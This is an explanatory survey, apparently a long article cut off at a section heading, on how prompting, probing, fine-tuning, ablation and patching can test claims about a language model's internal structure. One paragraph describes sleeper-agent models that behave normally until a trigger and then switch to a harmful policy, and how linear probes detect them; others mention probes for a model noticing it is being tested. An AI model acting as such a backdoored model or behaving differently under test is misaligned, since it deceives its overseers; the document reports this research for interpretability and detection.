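# What prompting, probing and fine-tuning can show about a language model's internal structure

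## Claims about a model's inside and three ways to test them

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next fragment of text is. To write an answer, the program picks a likely fragment, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. Researchers often want to make *structural claims*, which concern what a model's weights or hidden states contain or do, as opposed to what the model outputs. Examples are the claims that a model contains a representation of grammar or that a certain part of it handles arithmetic.

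Researchers commonly test claims about a language model's internal structure by prompting, probing or fine-tuning. Roughly, prompting changes the text that goes in, probing trains a small separate program to read the model's internal numbers, and fine-tuning trains the model itself some more. Any of these tests can succeed when the structure is missing or fail when it is there. Many disputes about the inside of language models are about how likely these two errors are.

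### Weights, layers and hidden states

The program first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its own stored numbers, called *weights*, adds up the products, applies some further simple arithmetic and passes on a new vector for each token, called a *hidden state*. The weights stay the same for every text, while the hidden states change with it. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, layers also contain *attention heads*, which carry information from one token's position to another. The hidden state at "are" in "the keys to the cabinet are" can therefore depend on "keys".

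Weights start out as random numbers, and a model in that state (a *randomly initialised* model) produces gibberish. In *pre-training*, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text. At each position, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and the training program compares them with the actual next token and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. (Some older models learned to fill in blanked-out tokens instead.) After billions of predictions, the model writes fluent text, although nobody has written a grammar rule or a fact into the weights by hand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers need only design the training process, and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

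### Five claims that sound alike

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the example of refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. Suppose someone collects a layer's hidden states for many prompts, labels each prompt by whether the model refused or complied, and trains a *probe*, a small separate model, to predict the label from the hidden state. If the probe beats guessing on new prompts, refusal is *decodable* at that layer. According to Joshi and colleagues, the result supports no stronger conclusion, because an earlier layer might encode some other concept that influences both the hidden state and the refusal. The probe would then be detecting a by-product of that concept.

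In *Same Evidence, Different Target*, Kong and Li (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of three models to predict whether a piece of evidence bears on a particular causal question. The probes reached a balanced accuracy of about 0.66, better than probes fitted to shuffled labels. Kong and Li state that this does not establish that the models use the information when they generate text.

How easily a property can be decoded is a separate question, and the answer depends on the decoder. The model computes its hidden states from the text, so they contain no information about the text that isn't already in it. A powerful enough decoder could therefore extract most properties of a prompt from the prompt alone. But layers can rearrange information into a form that a simple decoder can extract. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the eye. The signals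 that leave the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but they need much more processing before a linear decoder, which only takes a weighted sum, can extract it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) accordingly has separate levels of claim for "some decoder improves on a guess made without the hidden state" and "a decoder of a stated class recovers the property almost completely".

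A model *uses* information if altering that information inside the model changes the output in the predicted way. Baker and colleagues note that a state can hold relevant information in an easily decodable form without affecting behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) mention in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that such information can be left over from earlier processing.

Necessity is a claim about a component of the model, whereas decodability and use are claims about a property. A component is *necessary* for a behaviour if the behaviour gets worse without it. A model can use a component that is not necessary, because another pathway does the same job once the component is removed. A component may also be necessary for a particular behaviour, such as refusal, only because the model cannot write sensible text without it.

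Finally, an ability is *latent* if the weights already support it but ordinary prompts do not bring it out. Sleeper agents are an extreme case because their makers deliberately train them to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt, such as a statement that the year is 2024 and not 2023, and then switch to a harmful policy. A tester who never uses the trigger will see nothing wrong. Barez and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) used simple linear probes to identify the triggered cases almost perfectly, with an AUROC of over 99% (50% is chance and 100% is perfect). The probes detected something that ordinary prompting would have missed, but they did not show how the model produces the behaviour.

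Some of these claims support one another. A property that is easy to decode is decodable, and a model can hardly use information that is nowhere in its hidden states. But people mostly want to infer in the other direction, from decodable to used and from used to necessary, and those inferences are not valid.

### What each route changes

In *prompting*, the researcher changes only the input text and reads the output. If a new wording brings out an ability, the existing weights and that wording were enough to produce it without further training. But the wording may have given the answer away, and the researcher can learn little from the output about which internal process produced it.

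A model's outputs can settle little about its internal structure, as an experiment by Eftekharizadeh (2026) in *What Would Falsify It?* shows. Eftekharizadeh gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by a sentence in which a "domain expert" had picked a wrong option. In three models, that sentence raised the rate of choosing the wrong option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked for explanations, three of the four models tested credited the expert in at most 1.8% of cases. The computation that writes the explanation may not use the expert's opinion, or it may use the opinion without mentioning it. The transcripts are consistent with both possibilities, and collecting more of them would not show which is correct.

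*Probing* leaves the input and the language model's weights unchanged and trains a separate model, the probe, to predict labels supplied by the researcher from the language model's hidden states. The probe's accuracy depends on both the hidden states and what the probe learned from the labels, so researchers have to work out how much each contributes.

*Fine-tuning* is further training, so it changes the model under study. Researchers either update the model's own weights or keep them fixed and train a small set of added weights, called an *adapter*. They usually then measure *downstream performance*, the score on some task other than the one used in pre-training. That score is for the fine-tuned model rather than the model the claim was about, and the skill it measures may come from pre-training, the fine-tuning data or both. So if a researcher alters a model, fine-tunes it and finds that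 it still does well, concluding anything about how the original was built requires a further argument, which is often missing.

### Why a small intervention is better evidence

The less an intervention can contribute to a model's success on a task, the more that success shows about the model. Similarly, a teacher learns more about a pupil who writes a full proof after a one-word hint than about one who copies down a dictated proof. A short instruction can supply less of an ability than a prompt with fifty worked examples, a probe that computes a weighted sum can supply less than a many-layered one, and an adapter with a few trained numbers can supply less than fine-tuning all the weights on a large dataset.

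The problem does arise with complex methods of reading hidden states. Barez and colleagues cite a result by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that a complex enough mapping from hidden states to a proposed explanation can fit an arbitrary network, even a randomly initialised one. They also discuss readers that are fine-tuned language models and describe a hidden state in plain English. Such a reader may reconstruct the original prompt from the hidden state and then compute the answer itself. According to the survey, recent studies found this kind of failure to be severe and prevalent.

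Whether an intervention is small depends on how much information the researcher is looking for. A single word is a tiny intervention, but it can supply the whole answer to a yes-or-no question. Some researchers therefore measure interventions in bits, which can also measure how much information a correct set of answers requires.

### Controls, with an invented example

A *control* is the same intervention applied where the claimed structure is known to be absent, for instance to a randomly initialised model or with random labels. It measures how often the intervention succeeds without that structure.

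The following numbers are invented. A researcher starts at even odds that a model has a certain structure. Her test succeeds with probability 0.9 if the structure is present and with probability 0.8 if it is absent, because the intervention is big enough to do most of the work alone. The test succeeds. By Bayes' rule,

P(present | success) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53.

A test that detects the structure nine times out of ten sounds impressive, and it has moved her from 50% to about 53%. Now suppose she also runs the intervention on a randomly initialised model and counts the test as a success only if the real model clearly does better. Say this cuts the probability of success without the structure to 0.05 and leaves the 0.9 alone. Then

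P(present | success) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.95.

All the improvement comes from the ratio of the two probabilities, which rises from 1.125 to 18. In practice, a stricter test will also miss some real structure, but even if that lowered the 0.9 to 0.5, a success would still raise her confidence to about 91%.

A failed test is harder to interpret than a passed one. If the controlled test detects the structure 90% of the time when it exists, a failure should lower a researcher's confidence in the structure from 50% to about 10%. But that detection rate is usually only a hope. If the structure exists in a form that the test catches only 30% of the time, a failure lowers her confidence to about 42%, which is hardly worth reporting. Consistent with this arithmetic, Eftekharizadeh treats a result that fails its control as "not established" for the pathway tested, and never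 as proof that the model lacks the structure.

The choice of control matters about as much as having one. In the experiment with the expert's opinion, Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction in the hidden states (a particular weighted combination of their numbers) that tracked which option the expert had named. In the strongest case the fit had an R² of 0.95, and editing the hidden states along that direction shifted the model's predictions while it was explaining its answer. A random direction of matched geometry had a smaller effect, so the result passed that control. Eftekharizadeh then repeated the fitting procedure with scrambled labels. The resulting direction contained no information about which option the expert had named, but it reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, so most of the seemingly specific effect came from the procedure.

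### Ablation and activation patching

*Ablation* means removing or neutralising part of a model to see what changes. As the model processes a text, the researcher replaces the output of a component, such as an attention head, with zeros, its average over many texts, or noise. Barez and colleagues score necessity as one minus the ratio of the ablated model's performance to the intact model's, so 0 means no loss and 1 means total loss. To check whether the damage is specific, they recommend also ablating random components of the same size and measuring other behaviours. Performance may hold up even if the intact model uses the component, because redundant pathways may compensate for its loss.

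*Activation patching* copies a hidden state, or the output of one component, from one run of a model into another to test what it causes. For example, a researcher can run the prompt "The capital of France is", store the hidden state at one layer and position, and paste it into the same place while the model processes "The capital of Italy is". If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that hidden state contained something that affects the model's answer. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, write the effect of patching component k as F(patched run) − F(unpatched run), where F is a score such as how strongly the model favours Paris over Rome. They warn that the choice of F can change which components appear important, and that a badly chosen pair of prompts can produce hidden states that do not normally occur in the model. Lin and Liu (2026),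 in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, cite work by Makelov and colleagues showing that a patch can produce the expected change through a direction that the behaviour does not normally depend on.

Researchers can combine prompting, probing and fine-tuning with ablation and patching. After a probe locates a property, ablating or patching what it found can show whether the model uses that property, not just whether it can be decoded. With prompting, patching can show where in the model a change of wording takes effect. With fine-tuning, researchers may ablate a part of the model and then train the damaged model to see whether it recovers. Recovery is ambiguous, because the part may never have mattered or the training may have built a replacement.

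Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, applied several of these tests to the same attention heads. One experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the task of adding and subtracting clock times. Ablating five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, roughly a 6.5-fold drop in probability, while the largest drop on any other type of task was 0.486 nats. Probes could read the type of task from the selected heads. Restoring the leading head's original output over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Many papers would claim to have found a time-arithmetic head on this evidence alone.

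Quirke then copied that head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. If the head carried the instruction "add", this patch should have made the addition answer more likely. It did raise that answer's log-probability by 1.209, but a patch from a prompt that also called for subtraction raised it by 1.338. So the patch carried general context between prompts, not the operation. None of the tested heads transferred a computation cleanly in the roughly eight combinations of model and task that received the full set of controls. Quirke also tested whether the method could find a transferable state where one was known to exist. It did in some settings, but in only one of three small models trained for the purpose, so Quirke does not claim that the large models lack such states.

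### What the proposed standards ask for

Lan and colleagues open with two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same network behaviour. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their results couldn't be compared because of how the experiments were run. Episodes like this have led to several proposals in 2026 for what a paper must show before it makes a structural claim. Lan and colleagues want researchers to test every method on null baselines, such as random models and scrambled labels, to confirm that the results get worse there, and to report the cases that went wrong. They would keep such guidelines minimal and open to revision on a public reviewing platform, because passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

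Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to name the exact quantity they are estimating and to place it on Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. From lowest to highest, its rungs are association, the effect of an intervention, and what would have happened to the same input under a different intervention. Evidence from a lower rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. In a pilot study, they annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. They inferred the strength of each claim from verbs such as "encodes", and they acknowledge that some of the gap may come from habits of wording.

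Following econometrics, Lin and Liu recommend that a paper state in its abstract whether its claim is causal, name the strategy that supports the claim, list the assumptions behind it, say what would count against each core assumption, and explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails. They found no section dedicated to such assumptions in any of ten papers. Their larger audit of thirty papers also found none, but that result deserves little weight because the coders worked from abstracts and basic details of each paper, which would not show a section in the main text.

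Barez and colleagues propose the longest list of criteria. They would grade a finding on whether importance scores agree with the measured effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour the finding explains, how stable it is when random seeds and wordings change, its necessity, sufficiency and specificity, and whether it helps people predict what the model will do. They concede that the thresholds for passing are partly arbitrary and that applying all the criteria may require too many resources in large studies.

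A null baseline is probably the most useful item on any of these lists for the effort it takes, since scrambled labels undermined a result that had already beaten a random direction. The equivalent for fine-tuning is to train a randomly initialised copy of the model on the same data and measure how well it performs.

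## Reading grammar from hidden states with probes

Researchers have tested probes mainly on grammar. Linguists have labelled large collections of sentences by hand, which gives researchers correct answers to train a probe on. A model that learned by predicting text never received those labels. If a simple probe can recover them from the hidden states, the model may have worked out grammar for itself, though the probe's success alone doesn't prove it.

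Many of these labels are *dependency trees*, in which every word except the root is linked to the word it depends on. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the best-known probe of this kind, uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food". The words "the store was out of food" appear in a row, but the chef is out of food, not the store. In the tree, "was" is one link from "chef" and four from "store".

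### Turning tree distances into vector distances

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested a precise guess about how hidden states could encode such a tree. Words in a tree lie some number of links apart, and vectors also lie some distance apart. Perhaps the two match, once one ignores the parts of the hidden state that have nothing to do with grammar. Their *structural probe* is a matrix B that transforms each word's hidden state h. It gives the squared distance between words i and j as

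d(i, j)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ)).

Training adjusts only the numbers in B. For every pair of words in a sentence, it compares this squared distance with the number of links between the two words in the linguists' tree, and it changes B to reduce the average difference.

Squared distances represent trees better than ordinary distances do. If word a links to b and b links to c, we can place a at (0, 0), b at (1, 0) and c at (1, 1). The squared distances are then 1 from a to b, 1 from b to c and 2 from a to c, which equal the number of links between the words in the tree. The ordinary distance from a to c would be about 1.41. Squared distances can match any tree exactly if each link has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others.

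Hewitt and Manning scored the probe by connecting all the words of each test sentence with the set of links that had the smallest total predicted distance, then counting how many of the linguists' links were in that set. It included 82.5% of the linguists' links for BERT-large and 77.0% for ELMo, both language models from 2018.

Those percentages are hard to interpret without baselines. Linking every word to its neighbour scores 48.9%. Hewitt and Manning also passed ELMo's lowest-level word vectors, which ignore context, through a layer the same size as ELMo's own but with random weights, and the probe scored 59.8% on the output. So training the layer that mixes in context accounts for about 17 of ELMo's 77 points. That gain is still substantial, and it is the part of the score that reflects what ELMo learned.

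B could have up to 1,024 rows, but the score stopped improving beyond 64 or 128, so the information the probe reads occupies a small part of the hidden state. Hewitt and Manning concede that a deep network would parse more accurately from the same vectors. They preferred a weak probe because its success supports the stronger claim that one fixed transformation reveals all the distances in the tree at once. According to the blog post, though, a probe can address only a proxy question, whether the model encodes grammar in a form that this probe can extract.

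The method also works on newer models. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, trained structural probes on every layer of 32 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. In most of the models whose layer-by-layer results they plot, the probes perform best on a layer in the first half of the model.

### Random labels and selectivity

A random network is one control. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced another, which leaves the trained model alone and replaces the labels. Their main example is tagging parts of speech, with 45 tags for singular nouns, plural nouns, past-tense verbs and so on. For the control task, they draw a random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary and give it to every occurrence of that word. If "cat" happens to draw the tag for past-tense verbs, it is a past-tense verb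 in every sentence. No language model could have learned this from text, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the list. They define

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels.

They also trained probes to predict which word each word depends on in the dependency tree. In the control version, every occurrence of a given word attaches the same way, either to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last word. The results below are for ELMo's first layer above the word vectors, with the default settings. A bilinear probe compares two hidden states using a single matrix. Adding a hidden layer lets a probe compute more than a weighted sum.

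| Task | Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependency links | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency links | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised part-of-speech accuracy by a tenth of a point but lowered selectivity by more than twenty points. On dependency links, the deeper probe was slightly more accurate at predicting the control task's random links than the real ones. Dropout, the usual technique for restraining a probe, did not reliably improve selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised part-of-speech selectivity to 16.6 and kept accuracy at 97.2%.

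Low selectivity is a warning that a probe could have memorised the real tags. But a probe that can memorise random tags may not have memorised the real ones, so selectivity does not show how much of the probe's accuracy is due to the language model and how much to the probe itself.

Measuring selectivity can also reverse a conclusion. A linear probe predicts parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, and people had taken this to mean that part-of-speech information is mostly in the first layer. But selectivity is higher on the second layer, 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may give higher accuracy only because it makes the word's identity easier to read. For most English words, identity alone is a good guide to the part of speech.

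### Counting the bits a probe needs

Choosing a probe's size by hand until the control looks right is unsatisfying. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes measuring the probe's effort directly. In its setup, Alice has the hidden states and the labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If the hidden states have a clear relation to the labels, a probe can learn it from a few examples, and Alice then needs fewer bits to send the rest.

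In the *online code*, Alice sends the labels in blocks that end at positions t₁, t₂ and so on. She sends the first block without any compression. Then she and Bob each train the same probe on what Bob has received so far, use it to compress the next block, retrain on the larger set, and continue. With K possible labels and S blocks, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their hidden states), summed from i = 1 to S − 1,

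where pᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first i blocks. A label that the probe predicts with probability 1 costs nothing, and one predicted with probability 0.5 costs one bit.

Here is an invented example with eight words, two possible tags and blocks of two, two and four words.

- **Real tags.** The first block costs 2 × log₂ 2 = 2 bits. After two examples, the probe gives each correct tag in the second block a probability of 0.8, which costs 2 × 0.32 = 0.64 bits. After four examples it gives 0.95, so the last block costs 4 × 0.074 = 0.30 bits. The total is 2.94 bits.
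- **Random tags.** The first block again costs 2 bits. The probe has learned nothing useful for the second, which costs another 2, and reaches only 0.6 on the third, which costs 4 × 0.74 = 2.95. The total is 6.95 bits, against 8 with no compression at all.

Trained on all eight words, both probes might fit their tags perfectly. Final accuracy would then hide the difference that the code length reveals.

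ELMo's context-free word vectors gave a similar result. Voita and Titov's default probe scored 93.7% on real parts of speech and 96.3% on random tags, so by accuracy the random tags looked better encoded. The online code needed 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. When Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe designs, accuracy wrongly favored the random tags in eight of them, while code length never did.

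They also compared ELMo with a copy whose layers above the word vectors had random weights. The probe tagged parts of speech with 97.8% accuracy from the first layer of the trained model and 95.7% from the random one, so high accuracy alone doesn't show that a network has learned parts of speech. The code lengths were 192 kilobits for the trained model and 294 for the random one. For labelling phrases, such as noun phrases, they were 570 and 1,081.

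### Why the presence of information proves so little

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to the whole idea of using probes to find out whether a model contains grammar. They formalise "how much information the hidden states R contain about a label T" as mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before reading R, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains after an ideal probe reads R. A real probe can only overestimate the remaining uncertainty, so a better probe always gives a closer estimate. On this view one should use the most accurate probe available, however large, which is the opposite of what Hewitt and Liang advise.

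Pimentel and colleagues then show that the answer is known before anyone trains a probe. By a result known as the data-processing inequality, BERT's hidden states cannot contain more about the grammar of a sentence S than S itself does. Now assume that no two sentences produce the same hidden states. Then one could in principle run BERT backwards and recover the sentence, so the hidden states cannot contain less either. In symbols,

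I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S).

The first and last terms are identical, so all of them are equal. This equality doesn't depend on training, so a random network that gives different sentences different hidden states would contain just as much information about grammar.

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that each sentence has a unique hidden state, because there are countably many sentences and vastly more possible vectors, so two sentences are very unlikely to share one. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou and colleagues (2025) proved that different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states in standard transformer language models, both at random initialisation and after training. They also searched for collisions in real models and found none. It is therefore trivial to find that a hidden state contains grammatical information,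 in the sense that an encrypted letter contains its message.

The objection matters less in practice than the theorem suggests, as Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, across eleven languages. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits per word. A large probe on fastText vectors left 0.39 bits, and one on BERT left 0.23. In Turkish, the probe on fastText left 0.23 bits and the one on BERT left 0.36, so BERT appeared to contain less information than the word alone, which the theory rules out. The probe couldn't extract everything from BERT with the training data it had. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages on parts of speech, and in all eleven on dependency labels, by at most 12%.

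Pimentel and colleagues blame the limited training set for these impossible results and ask future researchers to define ease of extraction properly. They also criticise random-label controls because a lookup table solves such a task optimally. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, even though knowing a language involves memorising many words. This objection is fair if the aim is to estimate mutual information, but it has less force if the aim is to learn what the language model contributed, since a lookup table would work just as well on any vectors that identify the word.

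*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) replaces mutual information with a quantity that depends on how much training data the probe has. This quantity does not obey the data-processing inequality, so processing a sentence can increase the grammatical information available to the probe. Description length is a similar measure.

Ease of decoding also matters because every later layer of the model is limited in what it can extract from a hidden state. Grammar that a simple probe can extract is at least in a form that later layers could use. But measuring how easily a probe extracts the grammar cannot show whether later layers do use it.

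### Does the model use the grammar it encodes?

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that a probe can decode a property the model doesn't need for its task. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a property such as verb tense didn't help. Probes could still decode the property from the hidden states, partly because the pre-trained word vectors already encoded it. In synthetic tasks, probes decoded properties well above chance even when those properties varied randomly with respect to the task.

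*Amnesic probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2021) tests whether a model uses a property by removing it from the hidden states. The researcher trains a linear probe for, say, part of speech, then edits every hidden state to remove the directions the probe relies on. A new probe may still find the property along other directions, so the researcher repeats both steps until linear probes fail. The altered hidden states then pass through the rest of BERT. If its word predictions get much worse, and worse than they do after the removal of the same number of random directions, the model was using what the researcher removed. Elazar and colleagues found that how well a probe could read a property did not predict how much removing it worsened BERT's word predictions.

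It is hard to tell what deleting a probe's directions has removed. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe is likely to rely partly on features that merely correlate with the concept, even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Deletion may therefore remove other information the model needs, and may also leave some of the concept behind. A drop in performance could then come from losing that other information. If performance holds up, the model may still be using the property in a nonlinear form that linear deletion doesn't remove. Deleting random directions is a useful control for the amount of damage, but not for the loss of features that correlate with part of speech, such as word frequency.

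Agarwal and colleagues tested whether models with higher probe scores also behave more grammatically, as they should if probes reveal a model's grammatical knowledge. They measured behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs, covering 13 grammatical phenomena. Each pair consists of an acceptable sentence and a nearly identical unacceptable one. A model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

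For each of the 32 models, they trained the structural probe, a variant with a different mathematical constraint, and a probe that predicts which word each word depends on grammatically. They then applied the probes to the acceptable BLiMP sentences and tested whether the probe scores predicted the models' accuracy on the pairs. A good model might do well on both the probes and the pairs for reasons unrelated to syntax, so they added a control probe that predicts how similar two words with the same part of speech are in a set of fixed word vectors.

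After adjustment, the structural probe explained about 5% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy between models, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.117). The variant explained 3.5%, and the third probe explained none. Of the 13 phenomena, only agreement between words like "herself" and the nouns they refer to showed a significant relation, and only for two of the three probes. Even that evidence is weak, because the control probe, which has nothing to do with syntax, correlated strongly with accuracy on a test of irregular word forms.

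For subject-verb agreement, the link between subject and verb is the one that ought to matter. On individual sentences, whether a probe recovered such critical links matched whether the model passed the pair only 40 to 60% of the time across models.

These results are a good reason not to rank models' grammar by their probe scores. They are weaker evidence that models don't use tree-like structure. Thirty-two models is a small sample for a regression, and for at least one of the probes, the models' BLiMP accuracies were so similar that there was little variation to predict. Agarwal and colleagues also did not intervene on the hidden states. A model could rely heavily on its encoding of syntax even if that encoding doesn't match the conventions human annotators chose for their trees.

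### What else a probe picks up

Researchers also use probes to study concepts less clearly defined than grammar, such as sentiment, truthfulness and whether a model detects that it is being tested. A linear probe for a concept defines a direction in the space of hidden states, and people often treat that direction as if it were the concept.

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) uses a simple example to show that a probe can detect a concept perfectly and still respond to an irrelevant feature. Let T be 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and let N be an irrelevant feature that is also 0 or 1. One probe outputs T and another outputs T + 0.5N. Both separate the cases perfectly, because the second outputs at least 1 when the concept is present and at most 0.5 when it is absent. But only the second probe's output changes when N changes.

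Klein then measured how often this happens. One experiment used restaurant reviews, with service quality as the concept and food quality as the irrelevant feature. The two agreed 90% of the time in the probes' training data. On Qwen2.5-7B, nine probes were statistically indistinguishable from the best in accuracy. Rewriting a review to change only the opinion of the food moved these probes' service scores by 54 to 83% of the gap between good and bad service.

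In another experiment, Klein made negative product reviews more likely to be in the first person. First-person wording has no natural connection with sentiment, but the probes became more sensitive to it than to negation. Training them on data without this correlation removed most of the systematic effect. The sensitivity came from the probes' training set, so a researcher can reduce it. Another method is to choose between equally good probes by testing them on cases where the concept and the irrelevant feature disagree. This lowered the sensitivity in most settings, with little loss of accuracy.

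Probes for syntax have the same problem. Words that are close in a syntax tree are usually close in the sentence, as the 48.9% baseline shows, so a probe for tree distance will pick up word order unless the data or the scoring prevents it.

Even with clean labels, the wording of the prompts matters. Researchers usually find a direction for "this is a test" by taking the average hidden state over prompts that announce an evaluation and subtracting the average over prompts that look like ordinary use. They then score how well the direction separates new examples, and some have compared these scores across model sizes. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) paired each of six evaluation wordings with each of six ordinary-use wordings, keeping the task text identical, and obtained 36 versions of the direction.

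On four Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between score and model size was +0.94 with one pair of wordings and −0.82 with another, although both pairs used the same evaluation wording. Of all 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Two published studies had reported opposite trends, and both results fall within the range of these correlations. Directions from the same wording but different examples had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.37 for directions from different wordings. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variation in the score.

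Four models are very few for a correlation, and six deliberately varied wordings may exaggerate how much wording matters in practice. But the trend for a given wording was fairly stable when Noël recomputed it on separate halves of the examples, so sampling noise does not explain the differences between wordings. Averaging over many wordings would therefore improve the comparison between models considerably, while adding more test examples would barely help.

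### Readable directions and steerable directions

One way to test whether a model uses a direction found by a probe is to add that direction to the hidden states while the model is running and see whether the output changes as predicted. This is called *steering*.

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, did this throughout the training of Pythia, a family of models with publicly released intermediate versions. The study covered six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. It measured how well a probe could read the correct answer and how well the model's own output separated correct answers. It also tested whether steering along the probe's direction shifted the output more than steering along random directions of equal length. By step 1,000 of 143,000, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every size. The largest model's output was still near chance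 at that step, at 0.524, and reached 0.909 only at the end of training. Steering had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step. It did harm in four early combinations and helped in one other.

Xun concludes that during training, probes can read information from a model's hidden states before that information affects the model's output. Early success by a probe is less surprising than it sounds. A probe that is nearly perfect when the model has barely started learning may be reading something that the input text makes easy to read, much as probes can read parts of speech from an ELMo with random weights. The evidence that the effect on output comes later is from adding a single direction at a single layer, which Xun describes as deliberately the weakest form of steering. A replication on a different model family, OLMo-2, pointed the same way, but counted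 only as "weak" under rules set in advance.

There is also a reason to expect a probe's direction to steer poorly. Suppose each hidden state consists of two numbers. The concept raises the first number by 1, and both numbers carry the same random noise, unrelated to the concept. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, because this cancels the noise. But steering along the probe's direction would also lower the second number, which the concept doesn't affect. A better steering direction would change only the first number, as does the difference between the average hidden states with and without the concept.

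Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, with truthfulness and sentiment as the concepts. They built a continuous range of directions, from noise-cancelling ones to the plain difference of averages, and compared them at strengths that disturbed neutral text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of averages than the best direction for probing was. The exact optimum varied with the texts and the layer.

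So a failure to steer along a probe's direction is only weak evidence that the model ignores the concept, because the direction may work well for detecting the concept but poorly for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker calculated their directions from a formula, whereas Xun trained probes by trial and error, so their result may not explain all of Xun's failures. Still, anyone testing whether a model uses a concept should at least try steering along the difference of averages too.

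### When the reader is itself a language model

Every probe described so far needs labels for one property chosen in advance. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to take another model's hidden states as part of its input and answer questions about them in plain English. A researcher could ask the same oracle for the subject of a sentence, the tone of a review or the model's next step. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on a mixture of tasks and tested them on questions unlike those in training.

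This probe is worrying by the standards of Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, because it has billions of weights and can already parse English. If it reconstructs the sentence from the hidden states and then parses it itself, as Barez and colleagues warn can happen, its correct answer does not show whether the model under study represents grammar in a usable form.

Li and colleagues (2025) tested for it in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* They found that readers could do well on benchmarks from earlier work without access to the other model's internals, so those benchmarks are poor tests. In controlled experiments, a reader's descriptions often reflected facts stored in its own weights rather than those of the model whose hidden states it received.

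A better test uses information that the model reading the hidden states could not already know and that the input text does not contain. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models to hold new biographical facts or harmful tendencies, then gave the oracle hidden states from prompts that did not mention them. The oracle could recover some of this information, although it had not been trained on hidden states from fine-tuned models. This kind of test is hard to apply to grammar because any model competent enough to serve as the oracle already knows English. It would require a model trained on an invented language with rules that the oracle had never encountered.

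## Asking a model about grammar compared with measuring its probabilities

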